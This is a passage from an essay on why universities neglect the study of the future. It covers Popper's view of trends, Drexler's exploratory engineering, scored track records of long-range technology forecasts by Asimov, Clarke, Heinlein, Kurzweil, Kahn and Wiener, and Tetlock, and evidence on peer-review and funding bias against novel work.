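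Popper's argument also allows probabilities. One commenter on Hanson's post doubted their usefulness, because a forecast with a small chance of coming true hardly seems worth the effort, and one with a better than even chance usually rests on evidence so strong that the answer is nearly obvious. Another replied that it could be valuable to show that an event people give a 0.2% chance really has a 2% chance. Suppose the event is a flood that would cost a town £100 million. The flood probably won't happen next year on either estimate, but the expected loss is £200,000 a year at 0.2% and £2 million at 2%, and the higher figure might well justify building a wall.

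Trends are an uncertain guide to the future. Popper complained that historicists confused them with laws. A law of nature holds everywhere, whereas a trend describes only what has happened so far and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Another commenter on Hanson's post recalled predictions from 1907 that by 2007 trains would travel at 1,000 miles an hour and ocean liners at 100 or more. Popper still accepted that trends exist and that watching them can be useful. A forecaster who relies on a trend therefore needs to know what has kept it going and whether that will last. For train speeds, this might have included asking whether anyone would want to pay for the track.

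Physical limits are safer to rely on because they come from laws. Popper treated such laws as practical statements of what people cannot do. He took the second law of thermodynamics to mean that nobody can build a machine that is 100% efficient. A forecaster can use that law to rule out some futures without knowing what people will discover.

### Exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for writing about nanotechnology, has tried to use physics to find out what people could build as well as what they couldn't. He calls this exploratory engineering. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler says it explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside the "time-bound consequences of human actions". It isn't meant to predict what people will build or when.

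An exploratory engineer starts from physics that experiments have confirmed, sketches a device that nobody yet has the tools to make, and calculates what it could do. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler explains that this work resembles the first stage of ordinary design but has a different purpose. Nobody is about to build the device, so the engineer can leave wide margins for error and needn't find the cheapest design. The result is a lower bound on what future technology could do, because later engineers may find a better design but could still use this one if the calculation is right.

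Drexler's standard example is the rocket. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking or the engineering skill to build a large spacecraft, but physicists already understood rocket propulsion. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation that gives the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel and m₁ is its mass when the fuel has gone. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 8 kilometres a second. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres a second, as it can when hydrogen burns in oxygen, the logarithm has to equal 2. The full rocket must then have about 7.4 times the mass of the empty one, so fuel and oxygen make up about 86% of the total. (This ignores air resistance and gravity on the way up, which make reaching orbit harder.) Such a rocket is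 difficult to build, but possible. Tsiolkovsky could not have used the equation to predict that the first satellite would go up in 1957, or that the Cold War would help to pay for it.

Popper's argument doesn't apply to this method, because Tsiolkovsky was working out what followed from existing knowledge and didn't need to guess at new knowledge. But the method leaves out most of what people want to know about the future. The Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), which announced a lecture by Drexler, described the questions that physics and engineering can answer as a "limited yet illuminating range". Drexler's First Law, as given in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, goes further and states that physical technology evolves toward the limits set by physical law. In Popper's terms this is a trend and not a law, since it holds only while people want to approach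 those limits and are willing to pay. Airliners, for example, cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s, although physics allows much faster ones.

Even the limited questions can be hard to answer. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) argued that known physics permits atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines build things by putting molecules exactly where they should go. Hanson praised the book's courage and breadth and thought it Drexler's best. But the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether such manufacturing is feasible, how anyone might develop it, or when, if ever, it might arrive. One person can check the physics of a rocket by hand, but a molecular factory has far more parts that might not work. A lower bound on what future technology could do is reliable only if the design it is based on would work.

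### From eclipses to elections

How much people can know about the future depends on what they ask. Eclipses are among the easiest events to predict because few outside influences disturb the sun, earth and moon, their motions repeat, and astronomers know their present positions and the laws that govern them. Astronomers can say when the next eclipse will cross a given city with more confidence than historians can say what most of its inhabitants were doing a thousand years ago.

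The population of a country in twenty years is harder to predict, but everybody who will be over twenty is already alive, and death rates usually change slowly. The demographer has to estimate births and migration, and assume there will be no great war or plague. Longer forecasts are more uncertain because more of the people they count are not yet born, and neither are some of those people's parents.

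The cost of computing depends directly on new knowledge. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which made computing much cheaper. Each doubling needed inventions that nobody could have described far in advance. Yet someone who extended the trend in 1975 would have forecast well for a long time without foreseeing any of them. So Popper's argument doesn't show that every quantity that depends on discoveries is unpredictable. Many people had strong reasons to look for improvements, and their combined progress was steadier than the individual discoveries, like the heap of sand in Wells's lecture. Popper's warning about trends still applies, since the doubling could stop if the money ran out or transistors became too small to shrink further. Only a record of scored forecasts can show how far to trust such trends in general.

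The social effects of an invention are much harder to predict. An analyst in 1902 who knew that cars would get cheaper could reasonably have predicted that people would live farther from their work, provided that governments built the roads. To predict how far, or which towns would lose residents or become congested, the analyst would also have needed to know about wages, fuel, planning laws and what the neighbours would do, and the car itself might change each of these. Conditional claims about the direction of change usually seem to be the most anyone can hope for, and they are most of what Wells wanted from a professor of foresight. A warning in 1902 that the roads would probably be too narrow could have been useful even without a detailed forecast of the traffic in 1932.

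The result of an election in 2050 is almost impossible to predict. It is fairly safe to forecast that Americans will elect a House of Representatives that November, as scheduled. But some of the candidates are probably still at school, and nobody knows what will anger voters. A forecaster could give each of the two main parties a nearly even chance of winning, reduced slightly in case one of them no longer exists, and no amount of research today would improve that forecast much.

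### How much the evidence gap explains

Historians can answer more questions than futurists can, and in much more detail, because the past has left traces and the future hasn't. A historian can spend years studying the council of one small town in 1850 and keep finding things out, while someone who spent years studying the same council in 2150 would mostly be making things up. This is a good reason for universities to employ many more historians than futurists, and they would probably employ more even if nobody were prejudiced against studying the future, though we can't calculate from it how many historians there should be for each futurist.

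The fact that the past leaves traces and the future does not poorly explains why so few people work on the parts of the future for which there is evidence. If scholars went where the evidence is, many would study trends in technology and the limits that physics sets, and hardly any would study distant elections. Demography, an established profession that makes long projections, fits this pattern, but AI forecasting does not. There are decades of data on the price and performance of computers, yet the groups that forecast AI full time have about 45 staff between them. The asymmetry of traces also doesn't easily explain why there are 187 American research doctorates in history and one in futures.

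Thin evidence doesn't always keep scholars away. In 1984, searchers in Antarctica found a meteorite that was later traced to Mars. In 1996, a team at the Johnson Space Center suggested that ancient microbes had produced some of its features, including tiny, very pure crystals of magnetite like those some bacteria make on earth. Tests gave conflicting results on whether parts of the rock had formed at temperatures far too high for life, and most scientists remained unconvinced. Yet by 2002, according to Cleland, it was one of the most intensely studied rocks on earth. The researchers had no assurance of an answer, but they knew how to examine a rock, and their colleagues knew how to judge the results. People who study the future mostly lack such an accepted method, which may deter more researchers than the shortage of evidence does.

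## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

Perhaps few people study the future because those who try are usually wrong. If forecasts of technology ten or more years ahead did no better than guesses, a university would have good reason to hire a historian instead. Testing this requires collecting old forecasts, deciding which came true, and estimating how many an ordinary guesser would have got right. Only a handful of people have tried, and the scores they gave the forecasts range from 3% to about 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in their scoring methods.

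### What a scorer has to decide

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed the record of long-range forecasts in 2019 and found it hard to learn much from. People who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list a few old forecasts that look prescient, and sceptics list a few that failed badly. A scorer can avoid this selective picking by choosing a source beforehand, such as one book or one writer's essays, and scoring every forecast in it.

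Many forecasts are too vague to score. Anyone with the right statistics can check a 1977 prediction that the average American car would do 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But somebody predicted in 1964 that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another 1964 prediction was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled that prediction in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

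How sure the forecasters were also matters. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Those who got half their forecasts right were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Most long-range forecasters of the past gave no probabilities.

Scoring must also account for how difficult the forecasts were, since anyone can get a perfect score by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A scorer can do this by comparing the forecasts with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight line extended from earlier figures. Muehlhauser found that this comparison was rarely possible for old long-range forecasts, because nobody had taken such a poll and many of the forecasts had no earlier figures to extend.

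### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he picked them by searching online for the "Big Three" of science fiction, and that they are famous for entertaining people, not for being right.

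Arb left out the three writers' fiction and collected 475 files containing about a third of their non-fiction. It pulled out every prediction it could find and, with the help of contractors, marked each one as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky then kept those with a horizon of at least 30 years.

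| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score leaving out the ambiguous | Score counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the first of the two percentages. On the predictions Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein 1 right and 16 wrong. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two up in the air, and the 2014 World's Fair to show life-size ballet in a revolving transparent cube. (There was no 2014 World's Fair.)

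Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between, and called the overall record fine. Leech (2022) was slightly less positive in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, writing that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Neither compared the predictions with a baseline. Karnofsky admits this and says readers have to look at the predictions and judge for themselves how hard they were.

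The choice of writers may not have been neutral. One reader suggested that science fiction is more likely to become a classic if its future doesn't look ridiculous later, so the Big Three may owe some of their fame to good foresight. Another pointed out that Asimov wrote a lot about science and often discussed the future on television, which makes him more of a futurist than Karnofsky acknowledged.

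### A much lower score

In the same year, an engineer who had worked at Google graded a different group of forecasters and found them far less accurate. The engineer started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking favourites, and counted a prediction as right only if it had come true as written. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% (4 out of 59) and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of Alvin Toffler's predictions were too vague to grade.

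The engineer then looked at some people with better records, but chose them from memory, which made this part of the comparison less fair. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, most of them for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Microsoft executives in the 1990s gave too few dates for their predictions to be scored, but they foresaw in memos that the web browser would become a platform more important than Windows. These people knew their subjects in detail, whereas the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything. Dixon, for instance, saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many by 2005.

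Some of the gap between these scores and Karnofsky's comes from near misses, which the engineer counted as misses. Counting them the same way for the three science-fiction writers lowers their combined score from 44% to 37%. The engineer also refused to score statements that could hardly turn out false. Arb had given the writers credit for saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest" and that the results of pollution would become more apparent. Removing such statements would lower the writers' scores further, though nobody has worked out by how much.

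But the engineer accepted that the three writers still did much better than the futurists when near misses were counted as misses. So part of the difference seems to come from the people making the predictions. Kurzweil expected progress in almost every field to speed up, and predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By contrast, Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress wouldn't be very exciting.

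Kurzweil's scores vary widely with the scoring method. An article by his business partner Peter Diamandis counted 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. The engineer got the 7% from the list of predictions that the article cited. Volunteers also rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% were flatly false, and that the false and weakly false outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one. These figures pool all the volunteers' votes, 12% of which were for "true". The engineer objected that the volunteers skipped whatever questions they liked, so the share of votes isn't the share of predictions. Averaging the votes on each prediction gives 3 rated true, 32 rated false, and the rest in between.

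The engineer is right about the votes, and calling Kurzweil's record at twenty years "fine" is generous. But Karnofsky mainly claims only that thoughtful people can make interesting predictions decades ahead and be right fairly often, and a score of 37% for the three writers is compatible with that. Neither Karnofsky nor the engineer can show how well somebody without any special insight would have done on the same predictions.

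### Heinlein's spaceships and Wells's French

Verdicts on individual forecasts are often open to dispute. In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong. A reader objected that Heinlein needn't have meant mass space travel, and that Sputnik went up only eight years later. The researcher who collected the data replied that the preceding lines describe a frail old aunt living on the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant space travel for ordinary people. The reader checked the essay and agreed that the context considerably strengthened Arb's reading.

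The same reader thought Arb had scored too generously Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft by radar. Arb had marked it right, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. After the reader complained, the researcher changed it to ambiguous, but the reader still wanted it marked wrong. Karnofsky's method leaves ambiguous predictions out of the score, so the change would remove one of Heinlein's successes but wouldn't count as a failure.

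Changing one verdict has little effect on a score based on many predictions. Heinlein had 19 right and 41 wrong, so changing the space-travel prediction to right would raise his score from 32% to 33%. But only two of his predictions were difficult, about technology and definitely dated. One was wrong and the other was a near miss, which isn't counted in the score, so changing the wrong one to right would raise his score in that category from 0% to 100%.

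Reviewers have similarly disagreed about Wells, apparently without noticing each other's assessments. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Perfection* (2007) reports how Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, scored the dozens of predictions in *Anticipations*. He judged about 80% at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". The magazine lists as a success Wells's prediction that English, "but perhaps French", would become the dominant world language. *What we got wrong*, a review of failed predictions published by the European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS), says Wells thought all languages would soon merge into one, French. If both describe the same prediction, they reach opposite verdicts because one focuses on English and the other on French.

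Crabtree's 80% is probably the most flattering of these figures and deserves the least weight. One person did the scoring, the book was already well known for its foresight, and a prediction could be partly right and still be far off. Wells, for example, expected the New York area to grow to 40 million people, but it had 19 million when Crabtree was writing.

If scoring took less work, researchers could at least cover forecasters who aren't famous. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave one of Asimov's newspaper articles to OpenAI's o1 model in early 2025 and asked it to extract and score the predictions. The model found ten of Arb's fourteen predictions and gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb. An earlier model, GPT-4o, had extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the article on different runs. A more consistent model would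 make scores easier to compare, but somebody would still have to specify whether to count statements hedged with "may well".

### The professionals

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), about 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

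Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive. A second list in the book covers "less likely" innovations, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought the items on the first list were more than 83% likely. If so, they were hugely overconfident. But they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so it is hard to tell what they intended. Karnofsky suggests that people often seem to get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish mainly because they sounded so certain. A company could plan sensibly around a forecast with a 45% chance of coming true if the forecaster had said 45%.

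*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the best result from a panel of judges. Kott and Perconti searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for descriptions of warfare in 2020, left out those that were too vague, and took 81 statements from five sources. The sources included a defence think tank's report, the findings of a US Army planning project and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the army then judged whether each technology would exist by 2020. A technology counted as existing if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, offered it for sale or was using it even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

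Forecasts about sensing, communications, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar difference in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right but fewer than half of the others were.

The 0.76 is less impressive than it looks. The judges had to decide in or before 2018 what would exist in 2020. Some of the forecasts came from officers thinking about what the army ought to build, so they were partly plans. The list includes a prediction that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and another that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft, so one was almost certain to be right. Nobody counted the technologies that arrived without appearing in any of the five sources. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation,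 because an army that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it when an enemy uses it.

In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well only about one time in twenty, but an informed person in 1981 would presumably also have done better than chance.

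### Why dates are harder

Forecasts scored much lower in a 2013 study led by Fye, largely because its test was stricter. Each forecast gave a year for some event, and counted as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon before or after that year. An invention forecast in 1980 for the year 2000 had to arrive between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti would have counted that forecast as a success however early the invention arrived. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed Fye's test, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them more years of error.

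This research grew out of work for the US Department of Defense by Carie Mullins, a colleague of Fye's. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises Mullins's 2012 report. A forecast's method and time horizon affected its accuracy more than most of its other features did, and forecasters who used quantitative trends predicted timing better than those who relied on opinion. That fits the better results for computers, which had long runs of figures to extend. But nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, so those who used trends may have chosen easier subjects.

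Open Philanthropy later paid Mullins for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, published in 2018, and then advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. One reason was that it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which can produce odd results. For example, one forecast in its collection, made in 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was wrong as stated. The level reached 380 around 2005, five years late on a 28-year horizon, so the forecast would easily pass Fye's test. A climate scientist might call it a very good forecast whether they judged it by the level or by the date.

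### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run the most careful studies of forecasting, though mostly on politics and economics. He asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget over the next ten years. Since the answers covered every possibility, he could compare the experts with what he called a dart-throwing chimp, which would get a third of such questions right by chance.

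The "long-term" forecasts in the main results Tetlock published in 2005 mostly looked three to five years ahead. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had fallen due by then. Even so, people often cite the results as proof that nobody can see more than five years ahead, and Tetlock has encouraged them by writing that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy fell less between the short and the long forecasts than readers would expect from that quotation.

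Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. The superforecasters were also about as accurate then as they would be eight months later. This is encouraging, but most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, and even a one-year forecast is much shorter than a ten-year one.

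In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that change slowly and seldom, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders, possibly because a country needs years of visible work to build a bomb, while a border can move after a few weeks of war. So expert knowledge can sometimes help over long periods, at least with slow and partly technical developments. However, specialists can do better than generalists and still be inaccurate.

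### What forecasters get right

Some years earlier, after reading many old predictions, Muehlhauser suggested in *Futurism's Track Record* that educated opinion nearly always underestimated what would become technically possible. Futurists judged this much better, but they expected things too soon and were poor at predicting social effects or which inventions people would buy. These were impressions rather than scores, but most later scores fit them.

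Arb's figures allow a rough test, because the researchers separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about its effects on the economy and culture. Excluding ambiguous predictions, the three writers together got 51% right on what technology could do (110 of 216) and 35% right on its effects (61 of 173). Each of the three did better on what technology could do. Crabtree noticed something similar in Wells, who foresaw many machines but not that women might go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men.

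People's reactions to an invention seem to be the hard part to forecast. EUISS cites text messages, which engineers developed as a side-tool and the public took up at once, and Google's camera-equipped glasses, which flopped. The same review said that computer translation would always need a human translator, but millions of people now use it without one. People can also react to the forecast itself. Computers didn't crash on 1 January 2000, largely because programmers had heard the warnings and fixed the machines, yet a strict scorer would have to mark those warnings wrong.

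The record of long-range technology forecasts is uneven, and it supports some kinds of work on the future much better than others. Advisers deserve some attention when they say that a technology is physically possible and that its costs have been falling for twenty years, but much less when they name the year it will arrive or describe how families will live afterwards.

This record probably doesn't explain why the field is small, though. Wells complained in 1932 that the field lacked professors, seventy years before Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who wrote or funded the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check them. Universities can hardly have turned against the subject because of scores that nobody had calculated. A few famous failures, such as the leisure society, may well have put them off, but historians would also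 look unreliable if people judged them only by their best-known mistakes.

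## How scholars judge work about the future

Hardly anyone was scoring long-range forecasts, so universities must have judged the people who made them in some other way. Academics advance by impressing other academics. In the United States, a new assistant professor usually has only about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. A committee then reviews the person's publications, citation counts, and letters from experts at other universities.

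Suppose a historian and a forecaster both finish their doctorates in 2026. The historian asks how electric motors changed where American companies built their factories between 1890 and 1920. The forecaster asks how cheap batteries will change where companies build factories by 2056. The forecaster's answer would be more useful to a town deciding how much land to set aside for industry. But other historians can check the historian's answer against company records as soon as it is published. Nobody can check the forecaster's answer until 2056, about 23 years after tenure committees have judged both researchers' work.

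One commenter on Hanson's 2007 post blamed tenure for the imbalance. Another replied that history is much older than tenure, and that David Hume earned his living from his *History of England* while his philosophical works sold poorly. Committees could judge a forecaster's data and reasoning now, without waiting until 2056 to see whether the forecast was right. The delay is a serious problem only if people find that reasoning hard to judge.

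### What outsiders can admire

Hanson's explanation, which came out of a lunch conversation, is about readers more than committees. As the Overcoming Bias post gives it, the steps are:

1. How much attention academics give a subject depends partly on what educated people outside it think of the work.
2. These outsiders can read historians and be impressed by their apparent command of detail and careful analysis.
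3. They can then impress one another by quoting what the historians told them.
4. They find it much harder to do either with claims about the future.
5. So praise, and the academic attention that follows it, goes to history.

Hanson called this a best guess and wasn't very confident in it, but it does identify a real difference. If a historian mentions that it rained on the morning a factory opened, readers assume the historian has read through the local newspapers. They know a forecaster who mentions rain at a factory opening in 2056 has made it up. Each added detail is also one more thing that can turn out wrong, so forecasters can't show their skill through detail, the method that works best for historians. Hanson thought they might use vast computer simulations and decision trees instead, but most readers can't tell a good simulation from a bad one.

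A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that most readers can't judge theoretical physics or mathematics either, yet universities employ plenty of physicists and mathematicians. Hanson replied that intellectuals think the devices around them show that physics works, and that they have taken enough maths classes to believe mathematicians know what they are talking about.

This reply keeps the theory but changes its second step. Outsiders no longer have to judge the work themselves and only need some reason to trust the people who do it. Futurists have been able to give them little reason. Another commenter suggested that outsiders hold futurism to the same standard as physics, and that futurism hasn't met it. If that is right, a good public record of long-range forecasts would help the field, though it would take decades to build.

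The futurist boom of the 1970s is a rough test of the last step. Outsiders were evidently happy to read Toffler and *The Global 2000 Report*, and presumably to quote them. Colleges responded with new courses, as Hanson would predict, but few of the programmes lasted. Hanson could reply that people read these books much as they read science fiction, without trusting them. Or perhaps outside praise can start a field but can't keep it going.

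### No archive to go to

The main rival explanation in the thread is that futurists lack a standard method. The commenter who proposed it had read many careful and insightful papers about the future, but couldn't think of one by anyone whose main field was futures studies. Each good paper seemed to depend on its own idea for combining facts and reasoning to work out one aspect of the future. Tsiolkovsky's use of the rocket equation, for example, worked very well for rockets but would have been no help with telephones. A historian, by contrast, can study almost any part of the past by going to the archives, comparing documents, examining artefacts and interviewing surviving witnesses.

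A standard method makes a career much less risky. A historian of factories may discover nothing surprising but will almost certainly have something to write up within a few years. A forecaster may need a clever idea, and no one can predict when that will come. A standard method also lets a supervisor who knows nothing about electric motors tell whether a student has read the documents properly.

Hanson answered that sociology and political science also use a mix of methods. That is true, but a sociology student can learn to run a survey and use that skill on many topics. Futurists also have methods that students can learn, such as Delphi and scenarios, but the commenter complained that most people hold these in low regard, "and rightly so".

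A reader of a blog by the futurist Andy Hines explains that somebody might distrust Delphi studies because the researchers have to use their own judgement to choose the topic, the experts, the questions and the way of averaging the answers. The result is still a formidable table of means and standard deviations. The reader had seen peer-reviewed Delphi papers with fewer respondents than authors. Historians also use their judgement at every step, as the reader more or less concedes, but when two historians disagree about a document, they can both look at it again.

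The two explanations overlap, since a method that specialists trust might help persuade outsiders to trust those specialists. But Hanson's explanation implies that futurists need to convince the public, while the commenter's implies that they need a procedure an ordinary graduate student can follow, even if the public never hears of it.

### A subject without a department

In 2013, Nick Bostrom gave a longer list of obstacles to explain why so few academics study existential risk. The subject needs many disciplines, and no ready-made scientific method suits the biggest risks. Some foundational questions are also unsettled. One is what we can infer from humanity's survival so far, given that nobody would be around to notice if it had died out. Another is how to value people who may never be born. People also find it psychologically hard to think clearly about the end of humanity.

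Only some of this applies to forecasters, who can study batteries without settling the value of future generations but still need chemistry, economics, geography and some planning law. Bostrom also feared that any new money would go mainly to minor risks that an established discipline could study with familiar methods. The growth of AI safety looks a little like this, since far more people test existing systems than forecast future ones, though many of the testers would say their work is more useful.

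Karnofsky suggests a different explanation in *AI Timelines*. He doubts that forecasting transformative AI has "the right shape for an academic field". Political scientists ask how governments and voters affect each other, while the people who built the website FiveThirtyEight's election model asked who would win. Similarly, academic economists ask why recessions happen, while traders ask whether a price will go up. Karnofsky thinks AI forecasting is more like election modeling and trading.

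Academics may prefer questions about how things work to questions about what will happen because the answers are reusable. A good theory of how people vote will help with the next election, but nobody needs a forecast of the last one. The weakness of this explanation is that historians also study one-off events, such as a certain company's move to Ohio in 1905. Historians usually ask why something happened as well as what happened, but a forecaster could also try to explain why batteries would make companies move.

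### Getting published and funded

Both researchers now have to publish, which is partly a matter of luck. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), when the AI conference NeurIPS sent some papers through two independent committees in 2014 and 2021, about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve articles that psychology journals had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under made-up, less prestigious affiliations. The journals recognised three of them. Reviewers turned down eight of the other nine, mostly citing serious flaws in the methods. Scholars evidently struggle to judge ordinary work about the present, and the historian's main advantage may be having more papers to submit, and so more chances of acceptance.

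Journals don't seem to be biased against novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors rarely cite together. Their sample was 20,538 manuscripts sent to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 Institute of Physics journals, according to Jared Wadley's announcement for the University of Michigan, *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022). The more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about less novel ones. But Teplitskiy warned that novel ideas may fail earlier, before anyone writes a manuscript. Wadley adds that journals favour novel work that is well situated in the existing literature, and forecasters may not have much literature to situate their work in.

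Crossing disciplines can help or hurt a paper's chances of acceptance. *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) describes a study of 128,950 submissions to 62 science and engineering journals. Acceptance rose by 0.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the range of fields a paper cited, but fell by 1.2 points for papers whose titles and abstracts straddled fields. This penalty was smaller if the references were also varied or the paper went to a self-described interdisciplinary journal. Forecasters may therefore improve their chances by citing work from many fields while keeping the title and abstract within one.

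Proposals that mix research fields seem less likely to win grants. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals sent to an Australian government scheme between 2010 and 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and say what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to score every proposal from 0 (a single field) to 1 (an even mix of very different fields), with a formula that biologists use to measure the diversity of species. On the fitted curve, a proposal that scores 0 has about a 20.5% chance of funding, and one that scores 1 has about a 14.7% chance. The gap remained after allowing for the main field, the number of investigators and the institution. Panels may have been unable to judge all the parts of a mixed proposal, or mixed proposals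 may have been worse on average, and the study doesn't rule out either explanation.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe something close to an experiment, run at an American medical school, on how reviewers judge novelty. They collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and gave each of 142 reviewers fifteen at random, with names removed, to score from 1 to 10. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in an earlier paper. Other things equal, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel.

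That penalty is large but uncertain. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so "other things equal" depends on statistical controls for factors such as the topic and the author's record, which were available for only 689 of the 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal. Without controls, the penalty was about 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Only the most novel fifth of proposals were penalized much, and a little novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are less promising.

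The randomised part of the experiment counts slightly against Hanson's argument. Reviewers who had never published on hormone-related disease gave marks about 0.4 points higher than those who had. However, this may not apply to work about the future. A heart specialist reading about hormones will at least recognise the methods, but someone reading about factories in 2056 may not.

The European Research Council began in 2007 with the stated aim of backing "high risk/high gain" projects, which should have made it a good source of funding for forecasters. But Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, found that in its early years applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win a grant, even if they had also published highly cited ones. This mostly affected applicants early in their careers. Some of those who narrowly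 missed a grant then did less novel work, perhaps because they had learned that novelty wasn't rewarded. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) found a similar pattern in a Swiss programme, where scientists who did novel work were more likely to apply but got lower ratings.

Science|Business' *Novel ideas, bold bets*, a reply to the European study, points out that the difference was slight, and absent among senior applicants and those at top institutions. It therefore mainly affects early-career researchers at other universities. According to Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim*, the study also found that the Council's panels had so many proposals to read that they took short cuts. Reviewers who are short of time are unlikely to work through an unfamiliar argument about 2056.

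### Getting hired and keeping the job

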